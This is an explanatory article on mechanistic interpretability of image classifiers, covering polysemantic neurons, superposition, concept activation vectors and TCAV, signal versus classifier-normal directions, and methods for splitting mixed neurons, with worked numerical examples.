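# Monosemantic concept vectors in the hidden layers of vision models, and how to trace their interactions across layers

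## Neurons, directions and what "monosemantic" means

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Its hidden layers lie between the pixels and the scores, and each one turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability studies what these activations represent and how each layer's activations produce the next layer's. Much of its work on vision models uses concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent something a person could name, such as striped fur or a wheel. A concept vector is monosemantic if it represents one such thing and polysemantic if it represents several unrelated ones. With monosemantic vectors in several layers, a researcher can describe a prediction as a chain of concepts (fur and whiskers contribute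 to a cat face, which contributes to the class score) instead of a heat map over pixels.

### Layers, patch vectors and dot products

A convolutional network keeps the layout of the picture. Each hidden layer outputs a grid, and each cell holds a list of numbers, one per channel, called a patch vector. A channel is a pattern detector that the layer applies in the same way at every position. Researchers mostly use "neuron" or "unit" for a whole channel. In the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels, which gives 49 patch vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

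A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a token, a vector that every later layer updates. The common ViT-B/16 model has 196 tokens of 768 numbers each, plus a class token that collects information for the final decision. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) treats a token's vector and a convolutional position's vector as the same kind of object, calling both a "pointwise feature vector", so that the same tools can be used on both architectures. The equivalence is limited because attention mixes information between tokens, which means a token's vector can hold content from a distant part of the picture.

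Reading a vector along a direction means taking the dot product of the two, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ResNet-50 computes its class scores this way. It averages its 49 final patch vectors, takes the dot product of the average with a weight vector for each class, and adds a constant. A neuron in an earlier layer also takes a weighted sum of the layer before it, then usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers can easily use a concept that lies along a direction because they start from weighted sums. A single neuron is also a direction, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else.

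### Why single neurons disappoint

Individual neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts because they come with the network and don't have to be searched for. Researchers disagreed early on about whether neurons deserved this attention. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, traces the modern discussion to Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that individual neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

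Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested that claim quantitatively in *Network Dissection*. Their dataset had pictures with pixel-level labels for objects, parts, materials and colours, and whole-image labels for textures and scenes. For each neuron, they kept only the top 0.5% of its activations, scaled the resulting map to the size of the picture, and compared the highlighted area with each labelled concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the area covered by either. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since a neuron and a concept that each cover 1,000 pixels need to share only 77.

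They then rotated the activation space of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, by a random orthogonal transformation. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it exactly. Yet the rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop for both networks tested. So neurons match concepts better than random directions do, at least when only strong activations are considered.

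Many neurons still have no single meaning. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the individual neurons and weights of InceptionV1, a Google classifier from 2014. They thought most of the neurons were understandable, but one in a late layer, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it was responding to separate things rather than to a subtle property that cats and cars share. Such neurons make connections hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 possible links between concepts, and the weight alone doesn't distinguish them.

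The share of neurons that mix several meanings depends on the layer and the test. *PURE* (2024) divides each neuron's typical images into two clusters using CLIP, a model that places similar-looking pictures near each other. For a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the layer before the class scores, the images within each cluster were much more alike than the full set, which suggests that these neurons mix meanings.

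### Rotated axes, or more concepts than neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic for either of two reasons. The milder one is that the concepts have clean, separate directions that don't line up with the neuron axes. Suppose two neurons represent fur as (1, 0) and wheel as (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns fur into (0.71, 0.71) and wheel into (−0.71, 0.71), so the second neuron now gives 0.71 for both. But the two directions are still at right angles, and reading along the fur direction still gives 1 for fur and 0 for wheel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation of this kind to argue that polysemantic neurons are a property of the coordinate system, while the angles between concept directions are a property of the representation.

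The other reason is superposition, meaning that the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of 2,048 dimensions can fit at most 2,048 directions at right angles to each other, so any further concept must overlap with some of the others. Shi and colleagues take their definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Each concept's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must still recover the strength of every concept to within a stated tolerance, because overlap without recovery loses information.

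Olah and colleagues introduced the term "superposition" for something they believed they had seen in InceptionV1. Layer mixed4c has a clean car neuron, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has none, and the weights instead spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that this saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The case is suggestive because the network had a clean neuron and then mixed its signal into others, but it does not by itself establish that the layer holds more concepts than neurons. A car direction spread over dog neurons could still be at right angles to every dog direction, if those are spread out as well.

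Clearer evidence comes from networks small enough to understand completely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When each feature was rarely active, the trained networks stored more features than the layer had dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) found that a toy model does best when it gives each of the most important features its own dimension, has less important features share dimensions, and leaves out the least important. This would explain why InceptionV1 has both clean and mixed neurons in the same layer.

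Researchers don't yet know whether the toy-model results hold in real classifiers. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with capacity to spare, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis. It also warns that methods that search for sparse directions can find interpretable ones even without superposition, so finding them does not settle the question. The answer affects how many directions to look for. If the axes are only rotated, a new set with no more axes than there are neurons will separate the concepts. Under superposition no such set exists, and the search must allow for more directions than dimensions.

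### Three concepts in two neurons

The smallest useful example of superposition has two neurons and three concepts. Car is (1, 0), cat is (0.6, 0.8) and water is (−0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. These are values before any ReLU, so they can be negative. The second neuron is 0.8 for both cat and water, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them.

The reading along the cat direction is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 for cat, 0.6 for car, and −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28 for water. The car and water readings are interference, which occurs because their directions overlap with the cat direction. Subtracting 0.6 from each reading and replacing negative results with zero removes the interference and leaves cat at 0.4.

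| What the patch contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along cat | After subtracting 0.6 and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Water | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Car and water | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Car at double strength | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

In the fourth row, a car parked by a lake gives a reading of 0.88 and is classified as a cat, though there is no cat in the picture. Neither car nor water alone would have passed the threshold. The scheme therefore depends on few concepts being active at once in the same patch. It also depends on signal strength, since a very strong car signal is also classified as a cat, and a cat at half strength gives only 0.5 and is missed.

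### The linear representation hypothesis

The example takes for granted that an activation vector is a sum of concept directions. In a real network that is a hypothesis, the linear representation hypothesis. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the activation vector $h(x)$ for an image $x$ is roughly

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly the image shows it. Stated this way, the hypothesis is compatible with having fewer concepts than dimensions, and so with no superposition at all.

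In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) use a stronger version of the hypothesis that includes superposition. Both versions go by the same name. The stronger one has three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, any two different directions of length 1 have a dot product close to zero, and only a few concepts are active in any one vector.

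For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$, a classical result called the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, so the largest overlap in the two-neuron example, 0.6, is close to the minimum. For 16,384 directions in 2,048 dimensions the bound is only 0.02, which makes near-orthogonality a reasonable expectation for a wide layer, although a trained network's directions may overlap far more. Small overlaps also add up. Twenty other concepts at full strength, each overlapping by 0.02 with the same sign, shift a reading by about 0.4.

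An example from Shi and colleagues shows how much it matters that few concepts are active at once. A single neuron stores two concepts, one as +1 and the other as −1, each present independently with probability $p$. A decoder that clips at zero makes a mistake only when both are present, and it explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each concept's variance, which is 95% at $p = 0.05$ and 57% at $p = 0.3$. A linear decoder never explains more than 50%, however rare the concepts are. A concept may therefore be encoded even when a linear test for it scores badly.

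Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise what the directions represent. Chiaburu and colleagues call them at most necessary. A dictionary of directions could be large, nearly orthogonal and sparsely active, yet consist of statistical regularities in the pixels that nobody has a word for. Other researchers dispute that concepts take a linear form, with evidence that bears on the training of sparse autoencoders.

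### Reading directions and writing directions

So far, the cat direction has served as both the writing direction and the reading direction. The layer adds the writing direction to the patch vector when a cat is present, and the dot product of the patch vector with the reading direction is used to detect the cat. The two can be different vectors, and usually should be.

Suppose car is the only other concept. Reading with (0, 1.25) gives 1 for cat and 0 for car, which is better than the earlier 0.6. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) describes the general rule, taken from earlier work. A patch vector is a signal plus a distractor, and a good reading direction is at right angles to the distractor and has a dot product of 1 with the signal. If water is also present as a concept, however, (0, 1.25) reads 1 for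 water too. In two dimensions, no direction can read 1 for cat and 0 for both car and water. A compromise, roughly (0.45, 0.91), reads 1 for cat and 0.45 for each of the others. This leaves a wider margin than reading along the writing direction did, although a patch containing both car and water still reads 0.91.

The reading direction is for locating a concept in the picture, and the writing direction is for calculating how more of that concept changes the prediction. Suppose the class "lorry" has weights (1, −0.5) on the two neurons. Adding one unit of cat along its writing direction changes the lorry score by 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, whereas moving the patch vector along the reading direction, (0, 1.25), changes it by −0.63. Someone who used the reading direction to calculate the effect would conclude that cats count against lorries in this network, when they count slightly in favour.

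The literature uses "encode" and "decode" in opposite ways. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rebuilds the classifier's activation vectors from a few active units, and its encoder reads those activations. Doumanoglou and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, use "encoding" to mean that the classifier itself puts a concept into the activations.

| Source of the terms | Writing direction | Reading direction |
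|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, as in Chiaburu and colleagues | Decoder atom | Encoder row |
| Doumanoglou and colleagues | Encoding direction, signal direction, concept embedding | Decoding direction, filter |
| Shi and colleagues | Column of the encoder, feature direction | Readout direction of the decoder |

The term "concept vector" is also ambiguous. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods that tie concepts to a layer's activations. This line of work moved from single neurons to directions in 2018, with Net2Vec and TCAV. Some of the vectors are the weights of a classifier that detects a concept from the activations, and others are the centres of clusters of activations, which are closer to what the layer outputs.

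### Three meanings of "monosemantic"

Researchers also use "monosemantic" for at least three properties, and a direction can have one and lack the others.

Most often, "monosemantic" means that the images with the strongest activations show one concept. This is the easiest property to check, since it takes only a glance at the top ten images, but it is weak evidence that a neuron responds to nothing else. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1's top images would all show cars, although every cat also activates it at 0.6. Real neurons behave like this. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a tool for describing neurons in words, sampled images from further down the ranking for the most interpretable neurons of two networks. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but many images within the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to them. This is partly because the image set had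 few examples of each high-level concept, so good matches were bound to run out further down the ranking.

A stricter definition covers the whole range of activation. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on language models, defines a neuron as monosemantic if only inputs that share a single concept activate it. This assumes that each input represents exactly one concept, but a photograph of a cat on a sofa represents at least two. Using patch vectors instead of whole images reduces this problem but does not remove it.

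The network seems to use the weaker activations too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) found that masking lower ranges of activation in the last layer of the feature extractor changed predictions about as much as masking the highest range did. It also found that many of the labels for low ranges were vague mixtures of colour and background, such as "sky or blue", and nearly the same from one neuron to the next. A direction that passes the stricter test will therefore probably need a threshold, like the 0.6 in the cat example.

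In the third meaning, a monosemantic neuron or direction has one role in the computation, which means that the same inputs from earlier layers activate it each time and later layers use it for the same purpose. *PURE* takes a similar approach, separating a neuron's meanings by the circuits (the connected parts of earlier layers) that drive it. Tracing across layers requires this kind of monosemanticity, but a neuron can lack it even when the images that activate it all show one concept. Olah and colleagues describe neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to dog heads facing either way. The network builds left-facing and right-facing heads along separate paths, which inhibit each other, and then joins them. The images would suggest a single concept, but someone who saw the circuit merge two cases could reasonably split the neuron.

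All three meanings also depend on how concepts are divided, which no measurement settles. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts a neuron that responds only to lamps with one that responds to people and to brackets, but notes that the two kinds cannot always be told apart, because a broader concept can cover two narrower ones. Whether cat faces and cat legs count as one concept or two depends on whether "cat" is on the list of concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which has a vision-language model judge how selective neurons are, limits its claims to comparisons between groups of neurons and leaves the general definition open.

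## Finding a concept's direction from labelled examples

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can define it with example images and decide whether cat faces and cat legs count as one concept or two. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned such examples into a vector, which they called a concept activation vector (CAV), by training a linear classifier on a hidden layer's activations.

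### Fitting the vector

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network and record the activations. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's whole grid into one vector, so the last stage of ResNet-50 gives 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers per image.
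3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, and keep some images back for testing.
4. Take the classifier's weight vector, which is at right angles (normal) to the boundary between the sets and points towards the concept images. Scaled to length 1, this is the CAV.
5. Sort some new images by their similarity to the CAV and look at both ends of the ranking.

With 100,352 numbers per image, a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of images perfectly, including two random ones. High accuracy on the training images is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned the concept, so accuracy has to be measured on held-out images. Comparing held-out accuracy across layers also helps in choosing a layer. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers.

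The choice of negative examples matters too. To test whether a model's zebra predictions depend on stripes rather than on texture in general, it is better to use dotted and meshed textures as negatives than random photographs. The resulting vector, which Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV, represents the difference between stripes and those particular textures.

Sorting images by a CAV can reveal unintended content in the examples used to train it. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits.

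### The TCAV score

A good CAV shows that a layer's activations contain the concept, but not that the network uses it. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) addresses this by measuring how a class score changes along the vector. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to a concept with CAV $v$ is

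$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score rises for a small step along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small step along the stripes CAV raises the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures.

The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect. It is also uninformative in the last layer of many networks. In ResNet-50, for example, the class scores are linear in the final patch vectors, so the gradient is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. It can take intermediate values only if there is a nonlinear step between the chosen layer and the class score.

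Since random images also produce a CAV, Kim and colleagues retrain each concept's CAV, typically 500 times, against a different set of random images each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, the test removed a spurious high score for dots in zebras. But with so many runs, the test detects even small differences. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 0.53 passes easily, so a statistically significant concept may still matter little.

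To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. Accuracy on pictures without captions gave an approximate measure of how much a network relied on the image. TCAV scores followed this measure closely for cabs and cucumbers. When fifty people judged from heat maps over the pixels instead, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

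### The classifier's normal and the signal vector

The CAV is a reading direction because it consists of the classifier weights that best separate two sets of images, whereas TCAV needs the writing direction. The two differ whenever something unrelated to the concept varies in a direction that overlaps with the concept's, because the classifier adjusts its weights to cancel that variation.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a concept adds (1, 0) to their activations. A distractor, such as changing brightness, adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2) whether or not the concept is present, so the noise in the two neurons is perfectly correlated.

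| Concept | Distractor | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Absent | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Present | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Present | +2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

No threshold on the reading along (1, 0) separates the two groups, but a threshold on the reading along (1, −1) separates them perfectly. A linear support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin, so it finds (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the direction the concept adds.

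Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a different estimate, taken from neuroimaging. With a label $t$ of +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, the signal vector (they call it a pattern-CAV) is

$$s = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[a, t]}{\operatorname{var}[t]}.$$

For labels of this kind, $s$ equals half the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. In the table, the means are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so $s$ = (0.5, 0), which points exactly along the writing direction.

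As in the lorry example, the choice between the signal vector and the classifier's normal can reverse the result. If a class has weights (1, 2) on the two neurons, its score rises by 1 for a step along the signal vector, (1, 0), which gives a TCAV score of 1. The class score falls by 1 for a step along the classifier's normal, (1, −1), which gives a TCAV score of 0.

Pahde and colleagues tested the signal vector and the support vector machine's normal on networks where they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to some skin-lesion photographs, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts. They found the true direction by comparing activations for the same picture with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older classifier, the signal vector was closer to that direction than the normal on all three datasets, while the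 normal separated the images better. Rescaling the activations before training brought the normal closer to the true direction, but the signal vector was still closer. Their TCAV scores are not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who counted all images of the class rather than only those that contain the concept.

The signal vector also has a weakness, because it averages out only what is unrelated to the label. If 90% of the boat pictures and 10% of the others show water, the difference in means contains 0.8 times water's writing direction. The only way to remove it is to choose images so that water is equally common in both groups.

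### Entanglement, position and layers

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied such problems with Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple coloured and textured shapes. The dataset is useful because the experimenter decides which properties define a class and which occur together.

A CAV is entangled if it also responds to a concept other than the one on its label. In one version of the Elements dataset, colours and shapes were independent, and the CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity. In a second version, only triangles could be red, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. In a third, red and triangle always occurred together, and their CAVs were almost as similar as CAVs trained repeatedly for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had CAVs with negative similarity, so a CAV for red partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

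This affected TCAV. In the second version, red had a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading because the network never misclassified a striped triangle. That argument is plausible but not conclusive, because red guarantees a triangle in this version and a network could count it as extra evidence without making mistakes. They advise computing the cosine similarities between the CAVs of related concepts, comparing them with the expected dependencies, and treating entanglement as a possible explanation for any high TCAV score.

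CAVs can also depend on position, because flattening the grid gives every position its own weights. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the CAV into the original grid and calculate the length of the vector in each cell. Example images with stripes only on the left gave a CAV with large values on the left and almost none on the right. When the stripes could appear anywhere, the lengths were even across the grid when averaged over many CAVs, though a single CAV could still favour some positions.

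The remedy is to vary the concept's position in the example images and check the map. For a skin-cancer classifier, a CAV for dark corners should be strongest in the corners, while one for a ruler should be about equally strong everywhere. Training on patch vectors instead of whole grids gives one set of weights for all positions, but it requires labels showing which patches contain the concept.

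Position dependence is sometimes useful, as when it showed that a network had learned the position of shapes as well as their identity. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs made from shapes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those made from shapes on the right often scored no higher than random CAVs.

Finally, CAVs for the same concept in two layers can have different effects. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first in the earlier layer changes the later layer by exactly the second, for every image. A ReLU between the layers usually makes this impossible. Adding 2 to an input of −3, −1 or 1 changes the ReLU's output by 0, 1 or 2 respectively, so no fixed vector after the ReLU can match all three changes.

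Nicolson and colleagues measured the mismatch between layers' CAVs for stripes in ResNet-50. CAVs in neighbouring layers matched better than random vectors did, but some error remained even when the later vector was optimised to fit the earlier one. TCAV scores differed accordingly. Stripes counted in favour of tigers and leopards in a late layer but seemed not to matter in earlier ones, although classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. In the Elements dataset, the score for crosses changed from positive to negative between two layers. The researchers recommend fitting CAVs in several layers and reporting all of them. CAVs must be extended to pairs of layers to show how a concept in one layer produces a concept in the next.

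### Learning both directions without labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) jointly learn a reading and a writing direction for each concept from the patch vectors of a large set of unlabelled images. Their method, encoding-decoding direction pairs, is covered here with CAVs because it uses the same signal formula, with a learned detector in place of the labels.

Directional clustering finds the reading directions. Each concept $i$ has a reading direction $w_i$ and a threshold $b_i$, and a patch vector $x$ belongs to the concept's cluster to the degree $\sigma(w_i \cdot x - b_i)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training favours assigning each patch to few clusters, with memberships near 0 or 1 and a wide margin at the boundary. It also penalises clusters that are almost empty or contain nearly everything.

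The writing directions are signal vectors, with the reading $z_i = w_i \cdot x$ taking the place of the label:

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, z_i]}{\operatorname{var}[z_i]}.$$

The calculation uses only patches that the detector for concept $i$ accepts. If it used all patches, the car vector would include a negative tree component, because a patch rarely shows both and high car readings therefore go with low tree readings. The method assumes that the strengths of car and tree are independent among car patches. A further penalty pushes each concept's reading direction to be orthogonal to every other concept's writing direction.

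The last component, uncertainty region alignment, assumes that the network's class prediction should be uncertain when every concept detector is uncertain. It therefore moves each patch vector to a point where all the detectors are exactly at their thresholds. For example, with reading directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and thresholds 2 and 1, the patch (5, 0) moves to (2, 1). The rest of the network then processes the moved patches, and training adjusts the directions to make the class probabilities as even as possible. One variant moves each patch by the shortest route, and another moves it only along the writing directions.

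In a synthetic test with three concepts, two distractors and eight dimensions, each detector picked out one concept without error, and the signal vectors matched the true writing directions. Without the right-angle penalty, the detectors still worked, but the error in the extracted concept strengths rose from 0.06 to 0.31. The data followed the method's assumptions, so the test shows only that the procedure works when those assumptions hold.

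Doumanoglou and colleagues then applied it to the last convolutional layer of five classifiers and named the resulting directions using Network Dissection's labelled images. The table gives results for 512 directions in a scene-recognition ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation. Precision is the share of the patches a detector selects that show its concept, and recall is the share of the concept's patches that the detector selects.

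| Directions in ResNet18 | Precision | Recall | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.14 | 63 |
| Single neurons | 0.69 | 0.20 | 204 |
| Direction pairs, shortest route | 0.82 | 0.21 | 264 |
| Direction pairs, along writing directions | 0.81 | 0.20 | 269 |

Detectors trained with labels had a similar precision of 0.84 but a recall of 0.60. The unlabelled method therefore finds fairly pure directions, but each covers only part of its concept. Its advantage also depends on the network. In VGG16 it was about as precise as non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations by adding parts together, never subtracting them. In the other four networks its directions influenced the predictions less than PCA's, though often only slightly.

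Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their vectors, found without labels, with signal vectors computed from labels. A labelled vector counted as more influential only if it beat every unlabelled vector of the same name, and several unlabelled vectors often shared a name. The labelled vector won in only 34% of cases. They take this as a point in favour of their own vectors, but the rule makes the result harder to interpret.

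The method also cannot determine whether a layer uses superposition, because its right-angle condition can hold exactly only if there are no more concepts than neurons. The experiments stayed within that limit.

### Which activations carry the concept

A recall of 0.2 may be partly due to the activations themselves rather than a fault in the detectors. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared the readings of tokens that show a concept with those of tokens from images without it, in transformers for images and for text. For one set of images, even in the best layers, only about 40% of the concept's tokens had readings above the 98th percentile for tokens from images without the concept. Yet most images with the concept had at least one token above that level. The researchers call these extreme tokens SuperActivators.

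The resulting rule declares a concept present if the strongest token passes a threshold. In tests on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a vision-language model, with vectors from linear classifiers, the rule had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.83 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.67, and asking the model directly gave 0.69. For most concepts, detection was best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed. A lower threshold caught more true tokens but let in too many false ones. The best threshold varies by concept, so setting it requires labelled images. However, a fixed 10% did better than the strongest alternative on seven of eight image and text datasets.

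Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern by attention. Suppose an attention head compares tokens by their readings $s$ along a concept vector and writes the result back along the same vector. Token $i$ then changes to

$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\gamma s_i s_m}},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the writing and the comparison. Take eight tokens at 0, one at 1 and one at 2, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. One step moves them to 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. Both gaps were 1, and the upper one has grown to 1.39 and the lower to 1.27, so the strongest token pulls away. After many steps the strong tokens would become relatively similar again, but real networks seem to have too few layers for that. Heads of this kind existed for every concept and model they examined, and removing them narrowed the gaps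 more than removing random heads did.

This explanation does not apply to convolutional networks, which have no attention. Sparse autoencoder latents were an exception among the vectors tested, detecting concepts about equally well at every threshold, perhaps because their training already suppresses weak activations. The network may still use the weaker readings, since masking the low ranges of neurons' activations also changed predictions.

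## Splitting mixed neurons and clustering activations

Researchers can only use example images to find concepts that someone has already thought of. They can instead start from the network's activations and name the concepts afterwards. Some split a single neuron that responds to several things, while others look for recurring directions in a whole layer. Neither approach needs a trained autoencoder, though one splitting method uses the images' class labels.

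### Splitting a neuron by its activations

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) studies a late layer, with 2,048 channels, of the Google classifier InceptionV3. It uses images from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most of the classifiers discussed here were trained.

1. Run the images through the network, average each channel over all positions, and keep the 100 images that activate the chosen neuron most.
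2. Measure the distances between the 100 averaged activation vectors. Merge the closest images into clusters, then the closest clusters, and stop at a chosen distance (15 in their experiments). This step only sets the number of clusters.
3. Run k-means with that number. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Remove outliers, and drop any cluster with fewer than five images.
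4. Average the remaining vectors in each cluster and scale the result to length 1. This is the concept vector.

Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three pictures with a net-like pattern. The net cluster was too small to keep, so the method returned two vectors. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after the clean-up. Neuron 16 responded to many kinds of ellipse and produced a single cluster, which shows that the method can leave a monosemantic neuron unsplit.

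Neuron 1 responded to underwater pictures. With a stopping distance between about 14 and 17, it split into one concept for scuba divers and another for general underwater scenes, such as coral; above 17, it did not split. The user therefore decides how finely to divide concepts. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed, a much higher share than *PURE* reported for ResNet-50. A setting that separates divers from coral will give a higher count of polysemantic neurons.

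O'Mahony and colleagues tested the vectors by showing eight people the images with the largest readings along one vector, plus an intruder image from another. The participants found the intruder every time, and they agreed with proposed labels 97% of the time. The test covered only eight neurons, and only the top images for each vector.

The averaging step also has a weakness, because it produces concept vectors that include whatever the layer's activations have in common. A signal vector avoids this by taking the difference between two means, while these concept vectors are plain means. Suppose every image activates two neurons at about (3, 3), apples add (1, 0), and sports add (0, 1). The cluster means are then about (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.96, even though the directions added by apples and sports are at right angles. Subtracting the layer's average activation first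 would remove the shared part.

### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

A cluster's mean also includes other things in the pictures that have nothing to do with the neuron. *PURE* avoids much of this by clustering the neuron's inputs, weighted by how much each one contributed. For neuron $k$ and each unit $i$ in the layer below, the contribution is

$$R_i = a_i \,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial a_i},$$

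the unit's activation $a_i$ times the rate at which the neuron's activation $A_k$ changes with it.

Suppose the layer below has units for fur, parallel lines and sea, and the neuron sums their activations with weights of 1, 1 and 0. All four pictures in the table then give the neuron an activation of 2.

| Picture | Fur | Lines | Sea | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 2 | 0 | 5 | (2, 0, 0) |
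| Dog indoors | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Maze by the sea | 0 | 2 | 5 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Maze in a park | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2, 0) |

Measured by activations, the picture of the dog on the beach is 5 away from the dog indoors but only 2.8 away from the maze by the sea, so clustering would group the pictures by whether they show the sea. Measured by contributions, the two dog pictures are identical and the maze pictures are 2.8 away from them. O'Mahony and colleagues cluster activations in the neuron's own layer rather than the one below, but other neurons in that layer can respond to the sea and dominate the distances in the same way. A real example is neuron 1028 in a ResNet, which responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images differ in their planes and boats, so they are far apart when measured by activations.

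The procedure takes the neuron's top 100 images, computes the contributions for each and groups them with k-means, usually into two clusters. A new image goes to the cluster with the nearest centre. *PURE* tested this on the layer before the class scores in three ResNets. It cropped each image to the part that drove the neuron and measured the distances between crops with CLIP. Clustering by contributions gave tighter and better separated groups than clustering by activations, for every network and for two to five clusters. The groups were almost as good as those from clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels.

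The method fails when many of the top images belong to one class. Those images have nearly identical contributions, so they form one cluster and all the other images fall into the second. Because the method always uses two clusters, it also leaves neurons with three meanings partly mixed.

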